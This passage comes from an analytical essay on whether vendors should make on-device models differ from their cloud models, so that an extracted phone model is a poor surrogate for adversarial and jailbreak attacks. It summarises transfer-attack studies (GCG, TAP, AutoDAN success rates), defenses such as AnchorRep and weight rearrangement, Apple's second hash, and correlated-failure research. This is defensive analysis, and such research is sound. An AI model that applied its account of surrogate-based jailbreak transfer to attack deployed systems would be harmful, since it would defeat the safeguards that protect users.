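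Hardening only the on-device model can backfire, because hardened models may be better surrogates. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (*Defense That Attacks*, 2025) hardened 36 image classifiers and compared them with ordinary versions of the same designs. They used four small designs to create altered pictures, then tested those pictures on eight larger ones. The table gives the larger models' average accuracy on these pictures, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

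| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Hardened targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Hardened | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Pictures prepared on hardened surrogates worked better against both ordinary and hardened targets, and best against hardened ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that this is because hardened models rely on features that other models also use, so a change that disrupts those features is more likely to fool other models. Their ordinary model identified an ostrich largely by feather texture and patches of background, while their hardened one relied on the head, body and legs. A vendor that hardened both its models in the same way might give them a common weakness.

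Hong and colleagues got a different result when they hardened only the on-device models. Attacks that used these models against an ordinary server model succeeded on 44% to 59% of pictures, compared with 82% for an ordinary independent surrogate. The amount of hardening may explain the difference. Hong and colleagues trained their models on pixel changes of up to 8 on the 255-point scale, while Awad and colleagues used changes of up to 2 in training and 16 in the attack. Strong hardening might make a model too unlike an ordinary target to be a good surrogate. The hardening also made Hong and colleagues' models 10 to 18 points less accurate than ordinary ones. Unpairing would therefore be the better choice for a vendor concerned only about the sibling.

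Awad and colleagues also found that an ordinary model can be a good surrogate for a larger model of the same design family, such as a small EfficientNet for a large one. This is some evidence that a vendor should not make its on-device model by just scaling down its cloud model's design.

### Tests on language models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of divergence between a vendor's small on-device language model and its large cloud one. Similarity-unpairing would need changes for text, because the gradients of models of different sizes can't be compared directly. It might also help less, since many jailbreaks don't rely on gradients.

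In the closest experiment, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, trained a language model to represent harmful prompts differently from a second model, the *anchor*. They measured similarity with *centered kernel alignment* (CKA). Each model reads the same prompts, and for each model the researchers build a table K of how alike its internal states are for every pair of prompts. After centering the tables, they compare them:

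CKA = (K₁ · K₂) / (‖K₁‖ × ‖K₂‖)

This is the cosine similarity of the two tables. It avoids both problems Hong and colleagues had with activations, because the order in which a model stores its features doesn't affect the table, and the internal states can have different lengths.

Training only to lower CKA stopped nearly all the attacks but also made the model give garbled answers to harmless questions. Wertheizer and colleagues therefore added terms to the training objective that move the model's internal state on harmful prompts toward the one associated with refusing, and keep its states and answers on harmless prompts close to the original. The training used only 30 harmful prompts and took less than half an hour on one graphics processor.

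They then sent five defended models 2,000 jailbreaks prepared with GCG on 20 open models. No more than 1.1% of these worked on any defended model. Mistral 7B improved the most, from an attack success rate of 36% before the defense. The defended models gave no garbled answers in the tests, though some refused harmless requests more often, by up to 7.7 percentage points.

Several things limit what this implies for a phone and cloud pair. The training changes the model under attack, so the vendor would have to alter its cloud model. Hong and colleagues assumed no company would do this. The phone model would presumably be the anchor, but anchors from the defended model's own family gave less protection than anchors from other families. The training also teaches refusal directly, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from divergence. Attacks in ordinary language may also get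 through. TAP, which needs only queries, still succeeded on 42% of requests to the defended Llama 3 8B, down from 50% before the training.

The approach does have one advantage over unpairing the phone model, because it reduced the success of attacks prepared on many different models. It can therefore weaken attacks prepared on other surrogates as well as reduce the extra help an attacker gets from the phone model.

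Tan and colleagues tested a defense for companies that fine-tune a public model. Before fine-tuning, the company secretly changes the model's weights in ways that leave its answers exactly the same. For example, it shuffles the units inside some layers, or multiplies one set of weights by a random number and divides a matching set by the same number. The company then fine-tunes from weights that an attacker doesn't have.

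They prepared jailbreaks on the public versions of eight models. The defense cut the share that worked on the fine-tuned models from between 63% and 89%, depending on the parent, to between 16% and 34%. The best-known alternative they tried, which alters a model's internal states to interrupt harmful answers, left the rates at 48% to 67%. With the defense, accuracy on school mathematics stayed about the same, and the share of valid Python code fell from 83% to 80%.

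It isn't clear why this works. Each rearranged block still produces the same output under Tan and colleagues' own formulas, although they say the rearranged model represents text differently. Every jailbreak that works on the public model must therefore also work on the rearranged one until fine-tuning begins, so the protection must come from fine-tuning changing the two models differently. The rescaled weights may respond more strongly to the same training steps, which would move the model further from its parent. If so, a vendor might get a similar benefit by fine-tuning harder.

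Guessing the secret rearrangement helped an attacker only slightly, raising the best success rates from an average of 25% to about 30% with ten random guesses for each of three parents. Tan and colleagues accept that someone with the protected model's weights could closely approximate the rearrangement. A vendor would therefore have to rearrange the cloud model and ship the phone model unprotected. The two models would also need to start from the same weights, which is unlikely if one is many times larger.

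This defense is also limited because an attacker can prepare jailbreaks on other models. In Tan and colleagues' first experiment, jailbreaks from unrelated models almost never worked on the Llama 2 variants, but a stronger attack in the revised paper succeeded on more than 60% of requests for many combinations of unrelated source and target. The target's own parent was still usually the best source. The defense was tested only against jailbreaks prepared on that parent. If jailbreaks from unrelated models still work on a protected model, the attacker can use them instead and lose little.

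## Whether vendors should make the two models differ

Making the two models differ can at best reduce the sibling's added attack value (V) to zero, because an attacker who gives up on the phone model still has every other surrogate. A vendor has to weigh that reduction against the damage to the phone model and against what the same engineers could achieve with another defense.

### Reasons to diverge

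A vendor chooses which model to put on its phones. If that model makes its cloud model easier to attack, the vendor created that advantage and can remove it, but it can't stop attackers from downloading other companies' models or copying published jailbreaks.

Vendors that ignore the problem may well pick the riskiest option. Hong and colleagues found that the methods of making a small image classifier that took the least work, and those that kept the most accuracy, also helped the attacker most. Quantization, for example, takes little work and loses almost no accuracy, and quantized copies were among the best surrogates. Vendors therefore have the strongest reason to make the two models differ when the on-device model is a compressed copy of the cloud model. They also have a strong reason to do so for safeguard classifiers, which are often small enough to run on a phone unchanged.

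Making the two models differ might also keep one jailbreak from working on both. When someone publishes a jailbreak that does work on both, the vendor can fix the cloud model quickly, but phones stay exposed until their owners install an update. V doesn't include this benefit because it measures only attacks on the cloud model.

### Apple's second hash

In August 2021 Apple announced a system for detecting known images of child sexual abuse among the photos people upload to iCloud. The iPhone would compute a *perceptual hash* of each photo, a short code that stays the same when someone resizes or crops the picture. It would then compare this code, in encrypted form, with the codes of known abuse images. Apple's servers could read the matches only after an account passed a threshold, which Apple expected to set at 30 images.

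The hashing algorithm, NeuralHash, was part of the iPhone's operating system, so anyone with an iPhone had a copy. *NeuralHash update* (Bärlocher, 2021) reported that an outsider had replicated it by August 20. Other people used the replica to make collisions, pairs of unrelated pictures with the same code. In principle, someone could have used collisions to make an innocent person's photos look like abuse images.

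Apple's design had a further check on the server, according to its published threat model (Apple, 2021). Once an account passed the threshold, Apple would run a "second, independent perceptual hash" on low-resolution copies of the matching photos, to reject harmless pictures that someone had altered to fool NeuralHash. Human reviewers would then check the photos that matched both hashes before Apple reported anyone.

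The blog Educated Guesswork notes that Apple left the second hash out of its first announcement. It also lists the secrecy of the abuse-image codes as an imperfect protection against forged matches, because anyone with both the algorithm and a picture on the list could compute that picture's code.

Apple's reasoning was close to the argument for making the two models differ. Attackers could practice on the phone's algorithm, so the server needed a different one that they didn't have. But Apple put the different algorithm on the server, so it didn't have to make the phone's algorithm any worse.

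The second hash also protected only against false matches. It checked only photos that NeuralHash had already matched, so an abuse image altered to evade NeuralHash would never have reached the second hash. To stop harmful content from getting past a filter, a vendor needs a server filter that also checks content the phone's filter did not flag.

Apple never deployed the design, so nobody found out how well it would have worked. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) reports that Apple paused the plan in 2021 and told Wired in December 2022 that it had abandoned it. According to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023), Apple's reasons were that scanning would create "new threat vectors for data thieves" and could lead to bulk surveillance. Those are objections to scanning people's photos at all, so the cancellation isn't evidence against the second hash.

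### What the vendor gives up

The surest way to make the two models differ is to train the on-device model separately, with different data and a different design. Hong and colleagues reject this because the vendor would have to gather two datasets, maintain two training systems and fix the bugs in both. The on-device model would also usually be less accurate than one derived from the cloud model.

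Their own results on small images don't show that loss of accuracy. On CIFAR10, a MobileNetV2 trained from scratch was more accurate than the distilled ResNet18. The loss is probably more serious for language models, since distillation is a standard way to make small ones perform well. A vendor could distill from another company's model, as Apple partly does with Gemini's outputs, but it would then be shipping a model derived from that company's cloud model.

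Developers also want the two models to behave alike. Android apps that switch between Gemini Nano and a cloud Gemini model work best if both handle a prompt the same way. This is a reason to keep the models' ordinary answers similar. Similarity-unpairing mostly kept the phone model's accuracy within a few points, so two classifiers can respond differently to an attacker's small changes and still agree on normal pictures. Nobody seems to have checked whether two language models can do the same.

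Separate safety training also risks leaving one model less safe. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared models that differed only in the examples used to teach them to refuse. It measured how vulnerable each model was to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, then calculated the correlation between the models' vulnerabilities. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same prompts were the most dangerous for both.

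| Models compared | WildJailbreak prompts | Jailbreaks written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Same safety examples (the second of two sets) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Different safety examples | 0.39 | 0.82 |

Changing the safety examples made a large difference on the WildJailbreak prompts and none on jailbreaks that people had written. One of the two sets of examples came from Tülu 3, an open training recipe that includes WildJailbreak prompts. The low correlation may therefore mean that one model had learned to refuse such prompts and the other hadn't, which is not a difference any vendor wants. The test covered three base models but only two sets of safety examples, and other sets might separate the models more usefully. On this evidence, though, different safety data would not stop a hand-written jailbreak from breaking both products.

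### When a small model works for a large one

Some systems need a small model that agrees with the large one. In *speculative decoding*, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, keeping those that fit its own predictions. Suppose the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, independently of the others, and the small model drafts k tokens at a time. The average number of tokens produced by each pass through the large model is then:

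(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With four drafted tokens, this comes to about 3.4 when a is 0.8 and 2.3 when a is 0.6, so that fall in agreement would slow the output by almost a third. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) mentions a method that keeps updating the small model to keep it close to the large one.

Drafting for the cloud model is a weak reason to keep the phone model similar to it. A draft model normally runs beside the cloud model in the data center, because sending every draft over a mobile network would cancel the time saved. The vendor can keep that draft model similar to the cloud model and put a different one on phones.

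Cai and colleagues themselves used small models to detect jailbreaks before the large model runs. A guard that reads only the prompt misses many attacks, because the wording can look innocent. A guard that also reads the answer does better but has to wait for the large model to write it. In their design, a tiny model writes 20 quick replies to the prompt, and an existing safeguard classifier judges each one. If more than 15% of the replies look harmful, the system refuses the prompt without running the large model.

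This check missed 57% fewer GCG jailbreaks than a guard that read only the prompt, but only 8% fewer from AutoDAN, an attack that evolves its prompts by trial and selection. Both systems handled 98% of harmless prompts correctly. The check took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while waiting for a full answer could take more than five minutes on a single processor.

The method depends on jailbreaks for the large model also affecting the small one, but that may not require a vendor to keep its models similar. The two tiny models in the main tests, OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, were unrelated to the Llama, Qwen and Phi models they protected. GCG prompts generally affected them more than they affected Qwen2.5-0.5B, a relative of one of the targets. Weak safety training may be the reason, since a model that rarely refuses gives a clear sign of what a prompt is asking for.

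Cai and colleagues count differences between the models as a protection, because an attacker who wants a prompt to work on the large model without triggering the small one must deal with two ways of splitting text into tokens. But if a vendor used its phone model for early warning, the attacker could extract it and check each prompt against it in private. The study is therefore better evidence for running a small, different model on the server than for keeping the phone model similar to the cloud model.

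### Whether separate development gives independent failures

Training the two models separately is a perfect solution in Hong and colleagues' sense, which means only that V is zero. The models can still fail on the same inputs, in which case one discovery could break both products.

Engineers once assumed that separately written programs would fail independently, and relied on this in aircraft and railway control. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.

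The programs were very reliable: on a million test inputs, six never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, when about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Up to eight programs failed on the same input. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults examined first all affected programs from both universities. For example, several students overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so people working separately make the same mistakes there.

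They also warned against concluding that diversity is useless, and later analysis of their data supports the warning. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that a single program failed on about 698 inputs per million on average, and a majority vote of three programs on about 37. Diversity therefore helped a great deal, but far less than if the programs had failed independently, which would have reduced the vote's failures to about one per million.

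Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They accepted 48 programs from five coding agents, and two or more of them failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected. Changing the vendor often made no difference. Of the 158 pairs from different agents in which both programs sometimes failed, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

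Majority votes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program. Without that program, the single programs would have averaged 173 failures per million.

Voting itself doesn't help a vendor with a phone model and a cloud model, because the attacker only has to defeat the cloud model. Random test inputs also understate the risk from shared weaknesses, since attackers look for them deliberately. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) cites earlier work in which an attacker who targets a property shared by several classifiers defeats them all with the effort needed to defeat one.

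Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models, pairs picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. More accurate models agreed more often, even across companies. After allowing for accuracy, having the same developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points. In a larger set of 349 models, it raised agreement by only about 7 points after allowing for both accuracy and shared architecture. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

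Those are ordinary errors, but one study of attacks found a similar pattern. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) sorted attacks on five models into a grid of 625 cells and recorded which cells contained successful attacks. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap in those cells was 0.48 to 0.55 for three pairs of Claude models and 0.53 to 0.69 for pairs from different vendors. The Claude models therefore overlapped with each other no more than models from different vendors did.

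This can be reconciled with Tan and colleagues' experiment, in which jailbreaks often transferred from a parent model to its variants but almost never from unrelated models. Two models can be vulnerable in the same cell and still fail on different prompts within it. This is probably because most models share broad weaknesses, such as being open to a certain kind of story, while the effect of an exact string depends on a model's weights.

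If so, making the models differ can give some protection against exact attack strings but very little against broad weaknesses. Broad weaknesses don't add to V, because an attacker can find them with any open model. They limit how well divergence can keep one discovery from working on both the phone and the cloud, but they also make the phone model less valuable to an attacker.

A vendor that makes its two models differ has to check that they make different errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that retraining a model with a different random seed did little to make the errors differ. The errors of two such copies had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using models from different families doesn't guarantee different errors either. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models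 with the most similar errors were a Gemma and a Qwen.

Comparing the meaning of the models' answers can also mislead. Tieman and Markou (2026) tested two measures of difference on 38 models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. One compared the meaning of the models' answers to open-ended prompts. The other compressed two models' answers together, as a file-compression program would, to see how many patterns they shared, and corrected for which characters each model used. They then measured how much more often than chance each pair gave the same wrong answer on other tests.

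Pairs of models whose answers differed most in meaning shared as many failures as pairs whose answers differed least. By the compression measure, the most different pairs still shared more failures than expected by chance, but the excess was 48% lower than among the most similar pairs. Tieman and Markou conclude that diversity has to be judged against the particular failure it should prevent. For a phone and cloud pair, that means testing whether attacks on one model work on the other.

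### Spending the same effort elsewhere

Littlewood and colleagues examined a claim that several ordinary programs are always a better investment than one very good one. Voting tended to help more as the programs got better in Knight and Leveson's data, but mostly helped less in a second experiment. They concluded that a developer can't rely on diversity being the better investment, because it is very hard to predict how strongly the programs' failures will be linked. A vendor choosing between divergence and a better filter faces the same uncertainty, but can start with a simple calculation.

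Let S be the attacker's success rate with the sibling. Perfect divergence reduces it to S − V. A server-side classifier that stops a share f of successful attacks, whatever their origin, reduces it to S × (1 − f). The two are equal when:

f = V / S

| Case | S | V | Share the classifier must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier example of 100 requests | 65% | 5 points | 8% |
| Quantized copy of a CIFAR10 classifier | 100% | 18 points | 18% |
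| Well-defended cloud model, 25% transfer from the sibling (invented) | 25–31% | 19–25 points | about 80% |

A mediocre classifier would beat perfect divergence in the first two cases, but only a very good one would in the third. One version of Anthropic's classifiers stopped about 95% of the automatically generated jailbreaks that would otherwise have worked, which is enough to beat perfect divergence in all three cases. A classifier also makes attacks that don't involve the phone less likely to succeed.

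But such classifiers cover only certain subjects, and they cost money on every query, while divergence costs money mainly during training. For scams and other subjects that no classifier covers, divergence may be the cheaper way to lower the attacker's success, provided V is large.

Query monitoring works well alongside divergence between the two models. Monitoring catches long searches better than short ones, and a good surrogate shortens the attacker's search. A vendor that relies on monitoring therefore has more reason to make its phone model a poor surrogate.

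Protecting the weights leaves the phone model as accurate and as consistent with the cloud model as before. But the protection has to work every time, because one person who extracts the model can share it with everyone, and the copy remains useful until the vendor changes the cloud model substantially. Protection also achieves little if the vendor has published a model closely related to the one on the phone, as Google has with Gemma 4.

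### When each choice is best

Making the two models differ is the best choice when the phone carries a compressed copy of a model that also runs in the cloud and the vendor bans accounts after a few suspicious queries. If the shared model is a filter, the vendor can add an independent filter on the server, as Apple does, as long as it examines everything. This leaves the phone's filter as good as before. If the vendor can't afford another filter, unpairing the phone's copy is a reasonable second choice, although nobody has tested unpairing against attacks designed to get around it.

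For most phone language models, which are much smaller networks than the cloud model, adding server-side classifiers is better than making the two models differ. Classifiers are clearly better when direct queries or open models already succeed often, because V is then a small part of S. They are also better when an open relative is available, since the attacker could still use it if the vendor changed only the phone model.

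Monitoring is worth the money when attacks take hundreds of queries and replacement accounts are hard to get. Protecting the weights makes the most sense for a vendor that controls the hardware, has released nothing similar, and wants the phone model to stay close to the cloud model. Apple seems to be in that position with its language models.

The hardest case is a well-defended cloud model with a distilled sibling, no open relative and important subjects that no classifier covers. V could be around 20 points there, or close to zero, so the vendor should measure it before giving up the benefits of distillation. If V is large, the poor transfer between the two sizes of Llama 2, which Meta trained separately on the same data, suggests that the vendor might be able to stop exact strings from transferring by training its phone model the same way. This wouldn't require a second dataset, but the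 phone model would be somewhat weaker.
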